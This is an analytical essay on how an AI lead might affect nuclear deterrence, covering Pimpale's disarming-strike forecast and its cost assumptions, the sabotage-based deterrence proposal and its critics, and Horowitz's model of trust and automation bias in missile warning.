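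AI is harder to observe than satellites and missiles. A government can watch a rival launch a thousand radar satellites and has years to build decoys or more launchers. But Winter-Levy points out that if the rival only gets better at analysing data it already collects, nobody outside may notice. A force could then be vulnerable for a time without its owner knowing. Secrecy could also lead governments to overestimate a rival's AI, a mistake Singer expects.

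## Forecasts that a large AI lead would end mutual deterrence

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making satellites, missiles and interceptors much cheaper, even if it were never used to analyse satellite images. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s these lower costs could let a country with a large lead in AI disarm a nuclear rival.

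### From cheap engineering to a disarming strike

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has ruled out a disarming strike, and that a large AI lead would change this. AI would take over most of the design, integration and paperwork that make aerospace equipment expensive. The leading country's costs would fall by about a factor of ten, while its rivals' costs would stay the same. It could then afford several enormous projects at once, which together would let it destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons and shoot down the rest. None of this would require a new kind of weapon.

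The essay lists six requirements, and an attacker has to meet all of them at the same time:

| Requirement | How a country with cheap engineering might meet it |
|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Submarine-launched missiles that fly 2,000 km in ten minutes; cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow what they find |
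| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy all silos | Fast, very accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Small, accurate warheads that kill tens of thousands of people, not millions |

Missile defence matters most, because it decides how many weapons the rest of the plan can afford to miss. Whether it is worth building depends on the cost-exchange ratio, a measure from Cold War debates:

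cost of stopping one more weapon ÷ cost of adding that weapon.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost is 10, so the defence loses the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would be 0.1 and the rival would lose.

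But the example cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, while the essay predicts a fall of about tenfold, which would bring the ratio only to 1, with neither side ahead. The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. According to Pimpale's longer essay on the subject, each of America's current interceptors has a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If misses were independent, it would take four to raise the chance to 1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%. At $100,000 each, four would cost $400,000, which is still less than the cost of a missile with a single warhead. Against a missile that released ten warheads or convincing decoys, the defence would need 40 interceptors at a cost of $4 million, and the ratio would rise to 4.

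### Whether costs would fall tenfold

The evidence on costs comes mainly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, administration, sales and legal work take another 21–22%, and making and launching the rockets takes the remaining 31–51%. If AI eliminated all costs except production and launch, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70–80%.

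Pimpale reasonably answers part of this. Production costs include engineers' salaries and purchased components, and the price of a component often mostly reflects design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment also involves more paperwork, and workers with security clearances are scarce and expensive. So the savings could well exceed a factor of three. But some research money goes to propellant and test stands, which AI cannot make free, and nobody has shown that the savings reach a factor of ten.

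Some of the expected savings also have little to do with AI. In the longer essay, Pimpale starts from a price of $70 million for a US ground-based interceptor, guesses that a company like SpaceX could make it for a quarter of that without AI, and expects AI to bring it down to about $3 million. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. Including the silo, each interceptor would cost $38.5 million without AI and $24 million with it, a saving of less than 40%. Several interceptors could share a launch site, which would reduce costs without AI.

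Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $10 billion to build with AI's help and another $10 billion to launch. The launch estimate assumes that reusable rockets cut the price of reaching orbit from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At the current price, the launches would cost $160 billion. With cheap rockets but no help from AI, the longer essay's figures imply a total of roughly $100–160 billion. The United States, which spends over $800 billion a year on defence, could afford that over a decade. On these numbers, cheap rockets would do more than AI to make the system affordable.

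These cost estimates may be far too low, however. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. If his figure is closer to the truth, a tenfold saving would matter much more, but Russia could still overwhelm the system.

Orbiting interceptors are especially weak against salvos because only a few are near any launch point at a given moment. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile would take 10,000 interceptors and stopping ten fired from the same place would take 100,000. The defence would therefore need about 10,000 more interceptors, costing $2 billion, to stop an eleventh missile. A forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, gives a lower figure of 1,600 for one North Korean missile, which would still cost $320 million at the same price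 per interceptor.

The defence would face only the missiles that survived the first strike, which changes the cost comparison. If the strike destroyed 95% of them, the rival would have to buy 20 missiles for one more to survive. At $1 million each, that is $20 million, far less than either figure for the defence. If each missile cost $100 million, the rival would spend $2 billion, which equals the higher estimate for the defence. The cost ratio could therefore favour either side, depending on prices that the $1 million example leaves out.

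### Testing, building and countermeasures

A design also has to become working equipment. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. AI can design a rocket engine overnight, but engineers still have to build and test it. Skilled workers have also never written down much of the knowledge needed for mass production. In a hypothetical case, a project that needs five years of design and three of testing and construction would still take three and a half years if AI made the design work ten times faster.

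The construction would also be hard to hide, so an attacker that built the shield would probably lose the advantage of surprise. According to Pimpale, the most feasible strike comes without warning in peacetime, when most mobile launchers are in their garages and only a few submarines are at sea. But a government that had spent three years watching a rival put 100,000 interceptors into orbit would have strong reason to send more submarines to sea and more launchers into the countryside.

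Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that decoy warheads, one countermeasure to missile defence, often cost much less than the interceptors they waste. A submarine moving slowly at depth leaves no wake for radar to detect, and the lasers in Pimpale's plan work only in clear weather and down to about 200 metres. A state could also deliver a bomb without a missile, for example by smuggling it into a port. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop it near the coast, but the state that struck first would have to guard every important harbour.

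The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), takes the most sceptical view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Fearon argues even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. Pimpale answers that the leader could defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. That is plausible for countermeasures that need research, but less so for decoys and extra patrols, which need no invention.

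### Whether a rival would stay behind

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If the projects take at least two years, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished them, and could use it to design its own defences. The forecast therefore holds only if the lead grows, which might happen if governments stopped AI laboratories from leaking secrets to one another, or if better AI sped up further AI research.

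*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that an American lead would "probably not" be enough to end mutual deterrence with China, which has its own AI industry. Russia is in a weaker position because, despite its huge arsenal, it has almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay therefore predicts that Russia's power will fade even if nobody attacks it. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disarm. The claim that AI would end mutual deterrence thus looks weakest for the two countries that lead in AI and more plausible for other nuclear states.

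Pimpale expects that a country able to disarm its rivals would gain enormous bargaining power from the threat alone. Winter-Levy is more doubtful. He noted on 80,000 Hours that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and that America and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but can rarely make it do what they want. North Korea can retaliate, though, so the second example is weak evidence of how well a country could resist without a working deterrent.

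The essay has received few detailed direct replies. In the comments, one reader called it "obviously incorrect" without explaining why. Another thought the danger would begin much earlier than the mid-2030s, because governments would react before anyone had built anything.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that feared falling behind could try to stop its rival's AI before the lead became decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* on this idea. They expect governments to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, whether or not the rival could control it. Governments would therefore threaten to sabotage such projects. They could start by secretly degrading a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every power expected this, none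 would try to race ahead. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

The main criticism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it lacks a clear red line. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, while AI progress is much harder to see from outside. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised rivals.

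Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI research that runs without people is a usable line. They add that vague lines can work too, since American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and no rival has shut down the power grid. The example is weak because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The proposed line is also blurry, because AI already does part of the work of AI research, and a foreign spy would have to judge when it was doing all of it. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years.

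Another objection is about incentives. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, *G* the gain from finishing the project, and *C* any extra cost of being sabotaged, beyond losing the project. The threat deters only if

*s* × *C* > (1 − *s*) × *G*.

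If *C* is zero, even a 99% chance of sabotage deters nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. This response supports a more modest claim than deterrence, which is that sabotage can slow the racing state.

The proposal could also create a nuclear danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became too well protected to hack, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Early-warning systems cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, and Pimpale notes that many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. An attack on them could look like an attempt to destroy the government. The attacker would also have to take this risk early, when it had the least evidence,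 because bombing a data centre does little once the leader has trained its models and can run them elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and greater resilience over threats of preventive war.

### What forecasts of AI progress add

General forecasts of AI progress bear on the first link of Pimpale's chain, the automation of engineering work, but can easily be mistaken for forecasts about the last link.

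Pimpale's longer essay relies on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete. By the essay's account, models in 2026 could handle one-hour tasks with 80% accuracy, and that length was growing exponentially. Five doublings would raise it to

2^5 = 32 hours,

or four working days. The essay expects models to complete tasks of several days on their own in the early 2030s, which would need only about one doubling a year. If the length doubled twice as often, models would get there in two and a half years, so the first link could be in place well before the mid-2030s.

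Broader forecasts now give earlier dates too. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AI to match humans at most cognitive work within a decade. More than half of the surveyed experts also saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If such AI arrived in 2030 and immediately gave one country a sufficient lead, construction taking two to five years would finish between 2032 and 2035.

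The conclusion depends mostly on that "if". METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and an AI that writes excellent software may still be poor at working out why a rocket valve leaks. These forecasts also don't predict that one country will pull ahead, but faster progress makes a given lead more valuable. If the length of task doubled every seven months, a country seven months ahead could give its AI tasks twice as long as its rival could. If it doubled every three and a half months, the tasks would be four times as long.

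Sceptics think that how soon an AI lead could threaten deterrence depends on more than AI capability. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon and Paul Scharre argue that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Winter-Levy similarly argued on 80,000 Hours that even if a technology changed overnight, governments would need much longer to test it and rewrite their doctrine. If they are right, AI could make a new capability possible well before a military was ready to rely on it. An air force, for example, would still have to test a new satellite network, pay for it, train people to use it and trust it enough to risk a nuclear war.

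Bureaucratic delays on the attacker's side would not guarantee that deterrence is safe, because the defender can be slow too. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than rivals adapt. If bureaucracy delayed the attacker's satellites by five years and the defender's decoys by seven, the defender would still be exposed for two years. Some uses of AI also need little reorganisation. An intelligence agency can run better software on images it already collects, whereas an orbital missile shield needs factories and launch sites.

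Fast AI progress can support either side of the argument over whether AI changes nuclear risk in a unique way. People who expect one country to pull far ahead can cite METR's trend as evidence that AI will end mutual deterrence, which no earlier technology could do, while those who expect every major power to have similar AI within months can cite it as evidence that no lead will last long enough to matter.

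### Acting on a forecast

A government may change its nuclear forces before a rival has a new capability, because countermeasures take time. If it thinks a rival might be able to disarm it in 2035 and it needs eight years to build more submarines, it has to start by 2027, long before it can know whether the forecast was right.

Pimpale expects governments in this position to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and shorten the time for decisions. They might also threaten a rival's satellites or chip factories. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue similarly in Lawfare that if advanced AI threatens deterrence, states will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

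These reactions could prevent the forecast from coming true and still make the world more dangerous. If China doubled its launchers for fear of an American disarming strike, such a strike might never become possible. But there would be more nuclear weapons, and if China had also adopted launch on warning, its leaders would have less time to recognise a false alarm.

There is a precedent that did not involve AI. According to Pimpale, the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its warhead stockpile in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defence. The United States cancelled its planned orbiting interceptors in 1993 without deploying them.

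Evidence that any state has done the same because of AI is much harder to find. China is the obvious candidate, since it is building warheads quickly and appears to be moving toward launch on warning. Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will probably match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s, when Pimpale thinks a disarming strike could become possible. But the report attributes the buildup to China's wish to displace the United States and deter it from intervening in Asia. According to the Arms Control Association, China instead blames American missile defence and "war-fighting capabilities" for the threat, in the same government paper that mentions better early warning and rapid response and promises more survivable forces.

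Those reactions are close to what the anticipation argument predicts, but the stated cause is American weapons, not American AI. A sceptic can fairly say that fear of a disarming strike was driving the buildup regardless of AI. Those worried about AI can answer that it would worsen that fear, since cheaper missile defence is a central part of the forecast. Neither argument shows that AI has changed any Chinese decision.

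One reason may be that few leaders take the forecasts seriously. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to respond to it, including by attacking. That could change quickly, partly because of leaders' own statements. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a rival that believed him would have a reason to prepare. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as the driver of a dangerous race.

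Better evidence would be a budget request or leaked assessment that cited a rival's AI as the reason for new weapons or a higher alert level. A change that missile defence could not explain would also help. For instance, AI would more likely be the cause if China began hiding its launchers from automated image analysis than if it built another field of silos.

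## Horowitz's model of how trust in AI changes nuclear risk

Some analysts expect AI to make nuclear war more likely, and others think the danger is exaggerated. Michael Horowitz thinks both groups may be right, but at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (spring 2026), he argues that the risk depends on the gap between how well a system works and how well people think it works. He expects that gap to change as a technology matures, so the same kind of warning software could be dangerous in one decade and useful in the next.

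### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz divides the life of a technology into three stages:

| Stage | People's trust | Typical error | Example in missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Higher than the system deserves | Acting on a wrong output | An officer passes on a false alarm without checking the radar |
| Trust gap | Lower than the system deserves | Rejecting a useful tool | A government turns down software that would have exposed a false alarm |
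| Calibration | About right | Fewer errors of both kinds | An officer knows which warnings the software handles badly and checks those |

Overconfidence can also affect a potential attacker. A government that believes AI has given it a decisive advantage in surveillance may take more risks in a crisis.

Horowitz illustrates the trust gap with the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Their army probably fought less well as a result. Distrust can also kill people directly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Hays instead blames the automation. Both accounts could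 be true, but they suggest opposite lessons about how far to trust the machine.

Horowitz does not think every technology moves neatly through the stages, since an early accident could turn a military against AI and delay its adoption for years. He also thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, because officers who slightly underrate a good program will keep checking it. This seems right for a country with submarines that could retaliate later, since it would lose much less by doubting a real warning than by acting on a false one.

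### Why a middling pace could be the most dangerous

In Horowitz's model, the risk peaks when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. The danger is greatest if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, militaries will probably decide that it isn't ready, and if it improves very fast, engineers may fix the worst faults before those faults can do much harm.

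Some invented numbers show how this could work:

| Pace of progress | Chance that a military deploys the system | Chance of a serious accident if it does | Overall chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Middling | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

The bottom row assumes that fast progress makes AI reliable at the nuclear task itself, which may be false. Suppose AI improved quickly at everything people could test, and militaries adopted it for that reason, but its chance of a serious accident in nuclear warning stayed at 10%. The overall chance would then be 9%, and fast progress would be the most dangerous case.

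The model also fits some uses of AI better than others. Horowitz accepts that for surveillance, slower progress is simply safer, because better tracking could threaten a rival's ability to retaliate even if the software never made a mistake.

### Experiments on automation bias

The overconfidence stage has the most experimental support. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and press a button when a gauge entered its danger zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

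The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka reported in *Automation*, an account of the research for NASA, that students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

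Horowitz quotes the published study's conclusion that students without the aid did better, but this holds only for the events that the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses and students without it about 84. An experiment with 120 medical students, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a similar pattern. Students missed 38–47% fewer prescribing errors when the computer's advice was correct and 25–33% more when it was incorrect. A warning program could likewise improve officers' work on almost every night but make it much worse on the night of a false alarm.

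Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a related simulator trial. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), almost all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence.

A follow-up with 144 students is worrying for nuclear forces, which often use a second person as a safeguard. Two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, though the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor putting the word "Verify" on the screen helped significantly. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training,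 but they missed just as many events the aid did not announce.

Skitka also gave 70 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. She concluded that people follow bad instructions mainly because they don't check the other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. A command post could therefore show the raw radar data next to the AI's conclusion. But it could not tell its staff how reliable the AI is, as Skitka did with the students, because nobody knows how reliable the AI would be in a nuclear attack.

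### Whether experience leads to calibration

Horowitz expects knowledge and experience to bring people's trust in an AI system into line with its performance. His main evidence is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

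Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. People with the lowest scores had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think this happened because a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

These results only weakly support the three-stage model. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. The experiment also compared different people at one time, whereas the model describes how trust changes over the years. Finally, people with the least knowledge were wary and those with a little more were too trusting, which reverses the model's order of overconfidence followed by distrust.

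In the same 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn described a life cycle in which a mature technology ends with "overconfidence (albeit a more stable one)". By 2026, Horowitz had replaced that ending with calibration. The difference matters for nuclear risk because, under the earlier version, the danger from overconfidence would never go away.

The closest evidence on military officers comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

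This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because about half of the advice was correct, and people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. The total probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer the person already had right.

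Evidence from medicine suggests that long experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

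None of these experiments tested officers who work in missile warning or nuclear launch. Such an officer might watch a program perform correctly for years before its first serious error, and would then have to judge an event that nobody has ever seen. The officer would also have colleagues, strict procedures and separate sensors, and would know that a mistake could kill millions. These conditions could make automation bias weaker or stronger than it was among the students tested.

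### Whether overconfidence separates AI from older machines

Horowitz argues that AI is unique because it combines speed, overconfidence and judgment handed to an algorithm. He explains how speed increases the other two using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Time pressure pushes people toward System 1, and accepting the machine's answer is one of the quickest judgments an officer can make.

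This separates AI from other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, but not from older automation. The aid in Skitka's experiment ran on a 1990s desktop computer, and Horowitz, like Scharre, uses the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example.

The difference may instead be one of degree. Older warning software could report a launch, but a language model can also offer an opinion on what a rival intends, so people can defer to it on many more questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language may make automation bias worse, though it found no study that tested this directly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the worry that officers would become less careful as false alarms became rarer.

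### Why secure states might take fewer risks

Horowitz also predicts which governments will take the greatest risks with AI. He argues that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed or endurance, while a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more to gain from one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation would raise one country's chance of being able to retaliate from 95% to 97%, and another's from 40% to 80%. If both faced the same risk of an accidental launch, the second country would get 20 times as much benefit for that risk.

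The United States is Horowitz's example of a confident state. He notes that senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew, and that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions.

Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo and possibly a bomber. Horowitz suggests this is because Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting because they see themselves as highly vulnerable, but he offers no evidence that either has automated anything dangerous.

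Russia fits the hypothesis poorly because its huge arsenal should make it fairly confident that it could retaliate. Horowitz can explain its behaviour only by adding conventional weakness as another cause, which makes the theory harder to disprove. Russia might also want automation to make its threats more believable, a motive Schwartz and Horowitz study in their survey experiments.

North Korea would not be a clean test either. Horowitz argues separately that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between themselves and a launch. If North Korea automated its forces, outsiders could not easily tell whether vulnerability or dictatorship was the reason. China might be a better test, because its political system has stayed much the same while its arsenal has grown. If Horowitz is right, China's interest in risky automation should decline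 as its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack becomes more secure.

A rival's actions can also change a state's confidence. If American AI became much better at finding mobile launchers, North Korea might automate its retaliation. A confident and cautious United States could then face a greater risk of accidental war from a system it would never have built itself. Horowitz points out that insecure states may be the least willing to sign agreements that keep humans in control, so these agreements might leave out the countries that most need them.

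### Why the stages are hard to date

To know which stage a military is in, an observer has to compare people's trust in a system with its real performance, but nobody can measure how well a program would recognise a nuclear attack. Officers who trust a program that has never failed may be calibrated or overconfident, and only a serious error would show which. The model is therefore easier to use for explaining an accident afterwards than for predicting one.

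One military can also be in several stages at once. The Pentagon used AI widely in the war with Iran but moved slowly to adopt it in nuclear command. That slowness could reflect a trust gap or a sensible judgment that the technology isn't reliable enough.

Horowitz accepts that some technologies never go through a cycle of hype and disappointment. DVD players and MP3 players improved steadily, and people's expectations rose with them. AI might depart from the model in a different way, because trust in it might never stabilise. Officers who have learned where one program fails may not know where its replacement fails, so each major update could bring back the overconfidence of the first stage. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces the journal issue containing Horowitz's article, Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin describe trust as swinging between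 irrational scepticism and overconfidence. That may better describe trust in a technology that keeps changing.

Horowitz thinks the data do not yet support even a tentative conclusion about how AI will affect nuclear stability. His advice to teach operators and leaders about the limits of their software is sounder than the timeline, because such training would be useful at any stage. Skitka's results suggest that it would reduce some errors but leave others.

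### The forecast that failed

Horowitz cites a survey to show how much experts disagree about the pace of AI progress, which matters if the danger depends on it. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. By Horowitz's account, the average respondent expected AI to be able to do mathematics research in about 45 years, and the answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85.

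Horowitz was right that experts were uncertain, but the range of forecasts he cited in 2026 was far too late. AI was already solving famous open problems in mathematics that year, about 35 years ahead of the average forecast and several years ahead of the early end of the range.

Details of the survey explain only part of the error. Each question about a particular skill went to a random subset of respondents, sometimes as few as 24. AI Impacts' *Some survey results* explains that "math research" meant a narrow task, which AI should be able to do before it could replace a mathematician. That makes the forecast look worse, because the easier task should have come sooner.

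The failure weakens the argument that nuclear risks can be dismissed because AI is decades away from difficult reasoning. But it does not refute sceptics who think nuclear forces will change slowly. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" when answering the broadest question, about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Forecasts of that kind do not predict when a government would install a warning program.

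The failure also does not undermine the case for caution. The main worry is that a military will rely on AI before it is safe, which could happen in 2026 or 2061. Faster progress brings forward the decision to rely on AI and leaves less time to train officers and test the software.

Missile warning has nothing like the reliable checks that helped AI succeed in mathematics. AI could therefore be far ahead of the 2017 forecast in mathematics and still be at the most dangerous point in Horowitz's model for missile warning, where it is impressive enough for a government to deploy but not reliable enough to trust. Its progress in mathematics does not show that it is now on the model's fast and relatively safe path.
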